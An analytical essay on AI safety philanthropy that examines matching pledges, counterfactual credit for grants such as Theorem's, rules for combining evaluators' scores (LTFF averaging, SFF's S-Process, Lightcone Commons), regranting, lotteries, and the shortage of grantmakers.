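Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to LTFF in 2023 with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. It also explained that it would otherwise probably have spent this money on other grantmaking projects in its portfolio for the long-term future. Let a dollar to LTFF be worth 1 and a dollar to those other projects be worth *u*. A donor's dollar then had an impact of

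1 + 2(1 − *u*)

The donor tripled the dollar's impact only if the alternatives were worthless. The multiplier was 1.2 if the alternatives were 90% as good as LTFF, and 0.8 if they were 10% better than LTFF.

The LTFF match also had a limit, which it reached by December 21, 2023. Other donors had by then given at least $1.75 million, more than twice the $720,000 that EA Funds had expected over six months. A donor who gave in October had probably used matching money that someone else would have claimed by Christmas. A similar match for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community-building, had paid out only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, so donors there could still attract new money. The LTFF match brought in additional money overall, but most individual donors probably did little to increase the amount.

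The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes matching pledges, which promise a charity money at a set rate, such as 2-to-1, if it raises donations elsewhere. Most of the Freedom Track's 2025 recommendation for MIRI came with this condition. Whether such a pledge brings in new money depends on the charity's usual income. A charity that raises $500,000 every year can claim a $1 million pledge at 2-to-1 without finding any new donors, so the pledge has the same effect as an ordinary grant. A charity that usually raises $300,000 has to find another $200,000 to claim the full pledge. That $200,000 is useful leverage only if the donors would otherwise have kept it or given it to something worse. SFF could make the condition stricter by matching only donations above the previous year's total. However, SFF also wants to diversify charities' funding and make them more independent, and a pledge may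 help with both even if the total barely changes.

Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, all or nothing, on the condition that other funders contribute $10 million of their own. *Lightcone Commons* tentatively listed about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, about $2 million each from LTFF and the ARM Fund, and $300,000 from two individuals. These add up to about $14.3 million, so any one funder except Moskovitz could have withdrawn without endangering Tallinn's money. On these figures, only Moskovitz could claim that his contribution had secured it, because the other six would have been $700,000 short without him.

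Tallinn's claim to have attracted $10 million is also doubtful. LTFF and the ARM Fund exist to make grants like these and would probably have spent the money on similar projects. Tallinn could likewise have spent the $10 million through SFF. The condition may have been more useful for keeping funders from waiting for one another to commit. Funders could see one another's plans before committing, everyone had to approve the final allocation, and anyone who failed to pay within two months would be barred from later rounds. The platform also has a rule for splitting the cost when several funders want the same project.

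Oliver Habryka decided that Lightcone Commons would not give matching pledges to individual projects the special treatment they get from SFF. Applicants can mention a pledge, but evaluators treat it as ordinary evidence of cost-effectiveness. A commenter who had taken part in SFF welcomed the change because "lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual". The commenter also noted that a grant from Coefficient Giving, which is mostly Moskovitz's money, could count as a match for Moskovitz's money on Lightcone, and SFF grants could do the same for Tallinn's, even though neither would bring in a new donor.

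Habryka's approach fits the formula because an evaluator can estimate how likely the outside money is to arrive anyway, instead of multiplying the grant's value by two or three. But evaluators have to make that estimate themselves, and applicants have an incentive to present their regular donors as new ones.

### A closer look at the Theorem grant

In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel makes an unusually strong counterfactual claim about one grant. Jason Gross requested $10,000, and his request became a $1 million grant and then the company Theorem. Mendel writes that this wouldn't have happened if he had not been at the foundation. Gross and his co-founder, Rajashree Agrawal, agree that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

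The best evidence for this is the original request, because Gross made it before anyone knew whether the company would succeed. The founders' statement is weaker evidence because they made it after the company had succeeded, about a funder they have reason to thank, and Mendel published it in a recruitment post. Even the request isn't conclusive, since applicants often ask a funder for what they think it will approve and may have larger plans elsewhere.

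Gross had been interested for years in formal verification, the method Theorem uses to prove software correct. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, Gross's doctoral work at MIT included verified cryptography code that now protects web traffic. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross argued that AI models were already nearly good enough to write such proofs and that the remaining work was mostly engineering. Mendel had probably spoken with him by then, so we can't tell from the interview what Gross would have done alone. But someone with that background and opinion might well have started a company a year or two later.

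Other backers were available too. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross credits the theory team at the Alignment Research Center with funding his earlier research with Agrawal. That funding was for research on understanding models, so it doesn't show that the center would have paid for a start-up. Theorem later joined Y Combinator, a programme that invests in young companies, and raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. These investors arrived after the grant had helped turn an idea into a company, so their interest doesn't prove that they would have funded it at the start. Their interest does make it more likely that the founders could have found money once they had decided to look for it.

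Mendel also argues that no other grantmaker would have replaced him. When he got his job offer, the foundation told him he was the only candidate left. In the following year the team tripled and its annual grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. This fits his argument, but the foundation was also increasing its spending on AI, so the growth doesn't show how much one more grantmaker adds. A colleague thought that without Mendel the foundation would still have made grants in theory and interpretability, but fewer and less valuable ones.

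The table compares a favourable and a sceptical guess about what would have happened without the grant. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out whatever the other backers would have funded instead.

| Without the grant | Favourable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| No company | 60% | 20% |
| The same company a year later, worth three-quarters as much | 30% | 50% |
| The same company at the same time | 10% | 30% |
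| Share of Theorem's value due to the grant | 67.5% | 32.5% |

To justify the $1 million grant, Theorem would have to do about $1.5 million worth of good on the favourable guess and $3.1 million on the sceptical one. Either guess could easily be true, and the larger uncertainty is how much the company does for AI safety. VentureBeat reports that Theorem's method caught a bug that had slipped past testing at Anthropic, and that a customer used 16,000 lines of its code without anyone reading them. Such services could make AI-written software safer, but companies also pay for them, and VentureBeat mentions numerous other start-ups and laboratories working on AI and formal verification. Without Theorem, its customers might have bought something similar from one of them, which would reduce the grant's impact even if Mendel is right about the founders.

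The investors would probably have put their $6 million into another start-up, so the grant gets credit only for the difference in value between that company and Theorem. The founders, Mendel, Y Combinator and Khosla could each argue that Theorem needed them, so adding their claims together would count the same impact more than once.

Next time, before mentioning a larger grant, a grantmaker can ask the applicant to write down what they will do if they receive only the sum they asked for, and what they will do if they receive nothing. Those answers would be better evidence than anyone's memory after the company has raised $6 million.

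## Combining evaluators' scores and setting the funding bar

When several people have judged a proposal, the funder needs a rule for turning their opinions into a decision. A project that one expert loves and another thinks is worthless will be funded under some rules but not others. The funder also has to decide, based on its budget, how good a project must be to receive money.

### Averaging scores

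At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager, the principal investigator, assessed a proposal's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above its bar. In a 2023 post for donors, the fund said the bar had risen to 2.9 after earlier varying between 2.0 and 2.5.

Suppose three managers give one proposal 5, 4 and −3, and another 3, 3 and 3. The first averages 2.0 and the second 3.0, so only the second gets funded, although two of the three managers prefer the first. The first would have failed at the older bars too, because its average isn't above 2.0. If the fund had used the median (the middle score), the first proposal would have scored higher, 4 to 3.

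A higher bar also leaves less room for disagreement. If a proposal's first two scores were 5 and 4, the third had to be above −1.5 for it to pass at a bar of 2.5, and above −0.3 at a bar of 2.9.

Whether the average is right here depends on why the third manager chose −3. If the project could help someone build a more dangerous model, the enthusiasts may have missed that risk, and the low score is a useful safeguard. If the manager merely expects the research to lead nowhere, the project would waste money but do no harm. A fairer score would then be 0, which would raise the average to 3.0, and the proposal would pass. A funder that averages scores should therefore agree with its evaluators on what a negative number means.

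The limit of +5 causes a different problem. If one manager thinks a project is worth 100 times as much as an ordinary grant and two think it is worth nothing, the average of their valuations is 33 times an ordinary grant, but their scores of 5, 0 and 0 average only 1.7. LTFF's managers mostly tried to judge how likely a proposal was to reach the bar, and didn't intend their scores as valuations. They scored the clear cases less precisely, which is a sensible use of time if the only question is whether to fund a project, but the scores are then little help in judging which of two good projects is better.

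The result can also depend on who happens to vote. A proposal with a single score of 4 passes a bar of 2.9, but if a colleague adds a 1, the average drops to 2.5 and the proposal fails. An honest score of 2 would leave the average at 3.0, so a colleague who wants to stop the grant has a reason to give a 1 instead.

### What different bars pay for

The Long-Term Future Fund also described what it would fund with different amounts of money. Its staff ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. They picked applications at random from each funding range and blended them into fictional but representative examples.

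| Money for six months | Bar | An example of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended theoretical computer scientist to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
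| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of agent foundations research by someone whose earlier grant had produced no substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think is very useful ($2,000) |

A donor deciding whether to give in 2023 needed to look at the third row, because the fund could already afford most of the grants in the first two. Charities usually advertise their best work, which they would do even without the extra donation, so a list like this is more useful to donors than a list of past successes. It is still a rough guide, since the managers warned that the ranking probably didn't match any one manager's views very well, and a reader pointed out that picking examples without regard to their size could overrepresent small grants.

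LTFF raised its bar from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 because it was getting more and better applications while donations had fallen. This changed the result for many ordinary applicants. Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, described a common case in which a recent graduate of a leading university asks for 6 to 12 months of funding for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund. Zhang guessed that the typical application of this kind was just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5, so the same plan could have won a grant in October and been turned down in December.

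A funder could keep its bar steadier by saving money in good years. Otherwise it may fund projects that score 2.1 one year and reject projects that score 2.8 the next. LTFF evened out its spending over months but generally not over years. It argued that donors could decide when to give, that a large foundation could invest the money better in the meantime, and that donors had complained about funds that were slow to spend. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was trying to make the best grants over decades. LTFF's policy makes more sense for a small fund whose donors pay attention to its bar than for a foundation with one main donor, because nobody else will save on that foundation's behalf.

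The fund applied its bar only to proposals it evaluated in full. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted 50% of these proposals, but 37.4% of all applications. So it must have rejected about a quarter of all applications at the first reading (1 − 0.374/0.5 ≈ 0.25).

### The S-Process

SFF wanted a rule that would support projects with one strong advocate. In the S-Process, each evaluator, or Recommender, gives every project a marginal value function, which describes how much good the next dollar would do given how much the project has already received. The values normally fall as the amount grows. For example, a small non-profit's first $100,000 might keep it open, while its fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office.

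An algorithm then lets the Recommenders take turns. On each turn, it gives money from one Recommender's share to whatever that person values most, given what everyone has already funded. The table shows an invented round with two Recommenders, an engineer and a logician, who distribute money in steps of $100,000.

| Project | Engineer, first step | Engineer, second step | Logician, first step | Logician, second step |
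|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Definition of deception | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Training course | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

If the engineer and the logician each have $100,000, the engineer funds the probe and the logician funds the definition. A funder that averaged their values would rank the course first (6.5) and the probe second (5.5), so the definition would get nothing.

If each evaluator has $200,000 instead, the engineer pays for the course on the second turn. The logician also likes the course, but it already has its first $100,000 and the next $100,000 is worth only 1, so the logician gives the definition another $100,000. Averaging would produce the same grants. In this example, the choice of rule affects the result only when money is short.

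The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) explains that the Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their values between simulations. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. SFF warns that the final list doesn't represent the group's average opinion.

Jaan Tallinn, the funder, also gives each Recommender a value function, which determines how much money that person can direct. In 2025 the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, although SFF had planned for $2–4 million. They averaged about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million for each of the six on the Main Track and $0.6 million for each of the three on the Fairness Track. Applicants favored by a Freedom Track Recommender therefore had a large advantage. Tallinn can also ignore the algorithm. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000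 for Max Tegmark's group at MIT, to which Tallinn had already decided to give $1 million.

SFF gives the average opinion some influence through a simulated evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of all the Recommenders' value functions. SFF reports that this evaluator directed $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way, which suggests that many Recommenders liked it moderately. MIRI got $1.6 million from individual Recommenders and nothing from the simulated one. The average Recommender may still have liked MIRI, because the money from its supporters would have reduced the value of giving it more.

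SFF Recommenders who oppose a grant can't block it, but they can publicly disown it, and SFF puts an asterisk beside the grant for each one who does. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two asterisks and a recommendation of $667,000. Under LTFF's rule, two strongly negative scores could easily have led to its rejection.

The S-Process is more exposed than averaging to the unilateralist's curse, because one Recommender who overrates a poor project can get it funded. The damage is limited because that Recommender directs only part of the money and has to defend the choice to the others. Recommenders can also try to game the process. In the invented round, the logician could pretend not to care about the course so that the engineer would pay for it, then spend everything on the definition. Mowshowitz thinks such tricks are possible but would be obvious to the other participants, and reports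 that SFF shuts out people who try them.

A harder problem, in Mowshowitz's experience, is that one number has to reflect many conflicting considerations. For example, a Recommender may give a low number to a project they think is excellent because they expect another funder to pay for it, and the value function can't show that reason.

### Speculation grants

An application usually has to win a speculation grant before the Recommenders see it. This is a quick grant from a Speculator, who has their own budget. The application form requests one automatically, and a Speculator has until two weeks after the deadline to approve it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A Recommender can add an application without one, but this is rare.

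This makes the Speculators responsible for the first screening and gives them a reason to do it carefully, since they must spend money on every project they let in. It also gets money to applicants sooner, since most receive it within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. But a good project can fail because no Speculator understood it, in which case the Recommenders will probably never see it.

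If the full round recommends more than the speculation grant, SFF pays the difference. If it recommends less, the applicant keeps the speculation grant. The final amount is therefore the larger of the two:

final grant = max(speculation grant, recommendation)

An overoptimistic Speculator can therefore overrule everyone else. In 2023 MATS received an $885,000 speculation grant. SFF's Recommenders later recommended $48,000, and those at Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded, recommended about $298,000. MATS kept the $885,000, more than twice the combined recommendations.

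Such cases cost less in 2025. Seven organisations on SFF's list had speculation grants above their recommendations, and the excess totalled $0.59 million out of almost $35 million. The largest differences were about $150,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and $145,000 for the Center for AI Safety.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the cost

Lightcone Commons keeps the basic idea of the S-Process but allows many funders. Each evaluator submits a funding order, which lists what they would fund first, up to what amount, and what they would fund next. Funders can also submit an order, listing projects, evaluators, or both. For example, a funder might give the first $500,000 to one evaluator's choices and divide anything more between that evaluator and another.

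When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. If funder *i* has a budget of *B*ᵢ, its share of each dollar is

*B*ᵢ / (sum of the budgets of all funders who still want to give the project more)

Suppose one funder has $3 million and would support a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would support it up to $150,000.

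| Part of the grant | Funder with $3 million | Funder with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both support | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Next $50,000, which only the smaller funder supports | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Both funders pay the same amount, which is 2.5% of the larger one's budget and 7.5% of the smaller one's. If their limits were swapped, the larger funder would pay $125,000 and the smaller one $25,000.

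Under this rule, one funder's change of plan can also increase how much another pays. If the larger funder reduced its budget to $1 million, the two would split the first $100,000 equally, and the smaller funder's total would rise from $75,000 to $100,000. Every funder can therefore revise its plans whenever another does.

Splitting costs this way is fair if every funder is honest about what it wants, but it doesn't stop a funder from pretending not to want a project. If the larger funder left this project out of its order, the smaller one would pay the full $150,000 and the larger one would save $75,000. Funders can see one another's orders, so they may notice if one of them repeatedly leaves out projects it obviously likes.

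Evaluators who like the same project split its cost in proportion to the money funders have assigned to them. For a $100,000 grant, an evaluator with $2 million would pay $80,000 and one with $500,000 would pay $20,000. Funders only have to decide how much to trust each evaluator, not which one is right about a particular project.

*Lightcone Commons* dropped SFF's requirement for a speculation grant. Instead, staff rate every application from one to five stars, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. This should produce better-informed opinions, but an unusual project could go unread by evaluators because each assumes it belongs to someone else. SFF guards against this by asking each Recommender to at least skim every eligible application. By 2026, though, there were more than 200 eligible applications, and Mowshowitz found that nobody could keep track of so many.

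By mid-November 2026 the Lightcone Commons website listed the first round's grants as decided.

Both versions of the process take more work than averaging a few scores. Lightspeed Grants paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used roughly eight months of staff time, according to *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* The evaluators' pay was about 1% of the $9.6 million that Lightspeed recommended, which seems worth paying if it improved the choices even slightly. Spending the same $100,000 would be absurd for a fund that gives $200,000 a year, because it would equal half of the fund's grants.

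### Letting one person decide

Regranting avoids the need to combine opinions, and its main attraction is that an unusual project needs only one person's support. Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, gave $27,000 in prizes for existing work in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms explains that the choices reflect a "single perspective". Harms deliberately passed over several of the subfield's most important thinkers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, to reward less established people. A committee that averaged its scores might well have chosen the famous researchers, since every member would have known their work.

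The Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the largest experiment with regranting in this field, giving budgets to many regrantors in 2022. The experiment ended badly later that year, when FTX collapsed in a fraud unrelated to the regranting. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked what had gone wrong with the grants themselves. Young had heard that groups of friends began to perform for the regrantors among them, and that one regrantor had chosen people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and don't show how often such things happened.

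FTX had kept its regrantors' names private so that people wouldn't treat them differently. Austin Chen of Manifund, which publishes its regrantors' names, replied that he respected the reasoning but thought the secrecy might not have worked. If friends find out anyway, secrecy mainly keeps the information from strangers, who then can't apply to the regrantor or report a conflict of interest. Young suggested prediction markets on whether each Lightcone evaluator will turn out to have hidden an important conflict. Chen thought the biggest errors were the good projects that regrantors failed to fund, which nobody can find by looking through a list of grants.

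A funder can require more openness after the decision. Manifund reports that grantees of the grantmaking.ai round must post public updates every quarter. Outsiders can then judge each reviewer's choices for themselves.

On Lightcone Commons, the next round serves as a check on individual decisions. Suppose a direct grantor gives a project $10,000. If the round later allocates the project $25,000, the grantor gets the $10,000 back and the project receives another $15,000. If the round allocates $4,000, the grantor gets back only $4,000, and if it allocates nothing, the grantor's budget shrinks by the full $10,000.

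Good predictions therefore make a budget last much longer. A grantor who starts with $100,000, spends everything each round and recovers a share *f* of it will eventually make grants worth

$100,000 / (1 − *f*)

That is $500,000 if the grantor recovers 80% each time, and $200,000 if they recover 50%. But this rewards grantors for guessing what the evaluators will like, which is a problem if their job is to find projects the evaluators would miss. The platform encourages funders to partly correct for this by refunding some of the cost of projects that narrowly missed out and giving more money to grantors whose earlier choices turned out well.

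### Drawing lots among close proposals

Evaluators' scores near the funding bar may contain so little information that a funder could choose at random instead. In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the clearly good proposals, reject the clearly bad ones, and draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used lotteries for its Explorer Grants, and the British Academy introduced one for small research grants in 2022. These schemes show that a lottery is practical, but they are weaker evidence that it chooses research as well as a panel does.

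Pier and colleagues recommended a modified lottery after finding little agreement among NIH reviewers. The better evidence for a lottery is that, among well-scored NIH grants, scores are only weakly linked to later results.

To estimate how much a lottery might lower the quality of funded proposals, suppose a funder has 100 proposals, three reviews of each, and money for 28. Assume again that a single review has a reliability of 0.2, so the average of three has 0.43. If scores and quality follow a normal distribution, the funder might approve the top 21, reject the bottom 66, and draw 7 winners from the 13 in between.

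Even the highest-scoring of those 13 has only about a 60% chance of being better than the lowest-scoring. If the funder took the 7 with the highest scores instead of drawing lots, their average quality would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to be worth arguing over. If it paid for six more reviews of each of the 13, or 78 in total, it could raise the average quality by about 0.35 standard deviations. The extra reviews are probably worth the trouble for grants of $400,000, but probably not for grants of $5,000.

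A lottery for close cases suits a funder that makes many small grants and has few reviewers. It also stops reviewers from deciding those cases by favouring people they know. Because chance decides who wins, the funder can later compare winners with losers to learn what its grants achieved, although it would need many rounds to collect enough cases.

An alignment funder should look at the individual scores before drawing lots. Scores of 5, 4 and −3 have the same average as 2, 2 and 2, but a proposal with the first set may be brilliant or dangerous, and deserves a proper discussion in either case.

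Lotteries might also save applicants' time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines 300 people each spending a day applying for one year-long fellowship. Together they spend more than a working year, so the competition uses more research time than it funds. A lottery would help only if the funder also shortened the form. Applicants would still have to qualify for the draw, but they would have less reason to keep polishing a proposal that was already good enough.

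### Betting on a few large successes

The choice between these rules depends partly on where a funder expects its impact to come from. Hits-based giving, a term Open Philanthropy popularized, means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few successes can justify the cost of all of them.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000. It could choose safe projects that each do $150,000 worth of good, for a total of $15 million. Or it could choose risky projects that each have a 1% chance of doing $20 million worth of good and otherwise do nothing. The expected total is $20 million, so the risky projects are better on average, even though about 99 of the 100 will fail.

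A funder that believes this should be wary of averaging scores on a short scale, because the scale can't show that a project might be worth 200 times its cost. The S-Process and regranting suit risky projects better. Either way, the funder has to subtract any serious harm the failures might do from the value of the successes.

The usual objection to hits-based giving is that it can excuse any failure, since a funder with no successes after 100 grants can always say it expected most of them to fail. Both sides are partly right. Even with good judgement, the funder in the example has a 37% chance of no successes (0.99^100). A funder with poor judgement, whose projects each have a 0.1% chance of success, has a 90% chance of none. Its projects do only $20,000 worth of good on average, a fifth of their cost.

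If an observer starts out thinking that good and poor judgement are equally likely, 100 failures in a row should reduce the chance of good judgement to 29%, and 300 should reduce it to 6%. The excuse is reasonable for a while but becomes less believable with each failure. LTFF made more than 820 grants, which should have been enough for such a test if people agreed on which grants had succeeded, but in alignment they often disagree.

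This affects opinions of past research. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that didn't work out, even where others could see at the time that it would lead nowhere. He thought jobs and funding discouraged ambition. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research answered that he would rather celebrate research that people could be glad about before knowing the results, such as the Alignment Research Center's work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's internal workings in detail, had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something better.

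Shlegeris's standard is the right one for a funder because a grant's outcome doesn't reliably show whether it was a good bet. The standard is hard to apply because evaluators can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by reading a proposal, and in the example that difference separates an excellent grant from a very poor one. Grantmakers are also likely to remember a failed bet as more reasonable than it seemed at the time.

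A funder can rely less on such small probabilities by paying in stages. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects before they compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman criticises the programme for running science like a start-up accelerator. When alignment research takes years to show its value, the judges may end up choosing the team with the best presentation.

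## Evaluator time, delays and the use of AI in review

However funders combine evaluators' judgements, they need people with time to read the proposals, and alignment funders have few of them. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff were investigating and recommending AI safety grants worldwide. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it, but even 100 people would be few for the amount of money involved.

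According to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had only three investigators in late 2025 and expected to make more than $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. It committed $352 million of that in August alone, about as much as in the whole of 2025.

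Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 1% of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive an additional $370 million a year.

### What happens when nobody has time

The former grantmaker regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were probably good enough, or leave them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Lack of time also led Coefficient to close its AI governance call and contributed to some of ACX Grants' rejections. Individual feedback also takes time, and the Alignment Project didn't give any.

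Slow funding decisions can end a project before anyone has evaluated it. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* points out that people who can't get money in time may start a PhD or take a safer job instead. EA Funds also thinks large funders can rarely evaluate small grants or reply within weeks.

Established organisations can also wait for funding. Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient didn't fund them. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still need money. Some want to depend less on Coefficient, and some could use more money only for work that falls below its funding bar. More staff wouldn't solve either problem. But he also said that Coefficient can't check every grantee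 for new needs every few months, and that some renewals are waiting for an investigator.

### When ten more hours pay for themselves

Suppose an evaluator has read a $50,000 request and thinks it equally likely to be good, in which case it would do $120,000 worth of good, or worthless. Approving it immediately brings an expected gain of

0.5 × $120,000 − $50,000 = $10,000

Ten more hours of work would let the evaluator approve 80% of good projects and only 20% of worthless ones. The expected gain would then be

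0.5 × 0.8 × $70,000 − 0.5 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $23,000

The ten hours therefore improve the decision by $13,000, or 26% of the request. If other grants also do 20% more good than they cost, the evaluator would need to make $65,000 of them to gain as much. So the extra work is worthwhile if the evaluator would otherwise grant less than $65,000 in ten hours, or about $12 million in a working year of 1,800 hours.

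In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser expects a new Coefficient grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The table compares grantmakers who move those amounts with an evaluator who moves $1 million a year, keeping the benefit of ten hours of evaluator time at 26% of the amount requested.

| Grants moved per year | Grants moved in ten hours | Good lost by spending the ten hours on one request | Smallest request that justifies them |
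|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5,600 | $1,100 | $4,300 |
| $30 million | $167,000 | $33,000 | $128,000 |
| $100 million | $556,000 | $111,000 | $427,000 |

On these numbers, a Coefficient grantmaker should approve the $50,000 request without further work. If the request had only a 40% chance of being good, approving it immediately would lose $2,000 on average. Investigating it for ten hours would bring an expected gain of $16,400, but the grantmaker could gain $33,000 by spending that time elsewhere. The grantmaker should therefore reject the request, though an evaluator at a small fund should investigate it.

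The yearly averages probably overstate how much money an extra hour of evaluation moves, because a large renewal can move tens of millions of dollars with little work. An extra ten hours might move only a quarter of the average, which would make the request worth investigating even at Coefficient. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a conversation will change the project, as it did when Jason Gross asked Jake Mendel for $10,000.

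### The case for more full-time grantmakers

Muehlhauser argues that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually stay in an account for another year. Coefficient needs people for headhunting as well as for reading applications. One of Mendel's colleagues adds that a new specialist can open up an area nobody else on the team understands well. The technical team thinks the impact per dollar of its grants held steady as the team grew, but it was assessing its own grants soon after making them.

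Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on Muehlhauser's post, doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. He estimated that it had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. Many of those workers are employed by companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Abramovitch still disagreed, arguing that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers should run projects instead.

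His view has some older support. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its grants. But when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. More people reading applications wouldn't have done much to fix that shortage. The case for hiring therefore depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects, and another commenter, Aaron Scher, asked for evidence that they can. A reply listed several apparent successes but gave no success rate.

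Coefficient could also hire less selectively. More than 1,500 people applied in its spring 2026 round, according to a rejection email an applicant posted, yet Muehlhauser says the foundation often fills fewer posts than it planned because managers have little time to supervise weaker hires. Mendel fears that a much lower bar would do gradual, long-term harm, though he concedes that the team may have the balance wrong. Some recent graduates have done well in the job, so years of experience can't be the only criterion.

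Peter Slattery suggested that Coefficient give more people small budgets, then offer larger budgets or jobs to those who choose well. This would test candidates on real decisions instead of interviews, although results from alignment grants could take years.

### The case for part-time evaluators

LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, and only a few hours a week on grants. Its head, Caleb Parikh, defends this choice in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He doubts that evaluator hours are the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thinks it matters more that the field notices important ideas others have overlooked. He argues that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work, so they seldom know any area well enough to back an unpopular idea with confidence, and that past commitments may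 make them slow to change their minds.

But part-time managers made LTFF slow. They typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and applicants could apply at any time, so managers had to track many separate deadlines alongside their main jobs. LTFF's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited very long. By then the managers rarely discussed grants with each other. A former manager concluded that the fund should have hired people with more time and less expertise, and worried that busy managers were moving money within their own social circles with little supervision.

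The managers' other work also contributed to LTFF's closure in 2026. Parikh writes that he and his colleagues had opportunities that seemed more valuable than running the fund, such as Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons. He also mentions the legal difficulties of unusual grants and the arrival of other funders. The fund had roughly $3.7 million left. The managers are directing about $2.8 million of it to existing applicants and projects on Lightcone Commons, and the rest went to the Transformative AI Fund.

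EA Funds hopes that giving its new Transformative AI Fund full-time staff will repeat the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it credits mainly to a full-time leader. The Animal Welfare Fund is only one example, and raising more money doesn't show that a fund chooses better projects. The Transformative AI Fund promises quick and reliable replies but hasn't set a target yet. It plans to publish its response times in quarterly reports.

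Lightcone Commons keeps the part-time model but pays evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* tells them to expect at least 40–50 hours of preparation and another 20–30 hours each round. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, or about $570 an hour for 70 hours of work. Paid part-time work could attract researchers who wouldn't leave their jobs. A commenter on Mendel's post had approached about ten people about becoming Coefficient grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to give up research but were interested in regranting.

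A mixed arrangement would avoid some of LTFF's problems. Full-time staff could handle deadlines, payments and routine checks, and researchers could use their limited hours for the technical questions. Part-time evaluators also make most sense for small grants, because an hour of their time would otherwise direct far less money than an hour of staff time at Coefficient.

### Moving money with less judgement

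Funders can also spend more money per hour of evaluation. The easiest way is to make larger grants to organisations they already know, though this does little for people no funder knows yet. In 2026 Mendel and a colleague recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, the equivalent of 1,400 grants of $50,000. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million in AI safety and other catastrophic risks date from 2026.

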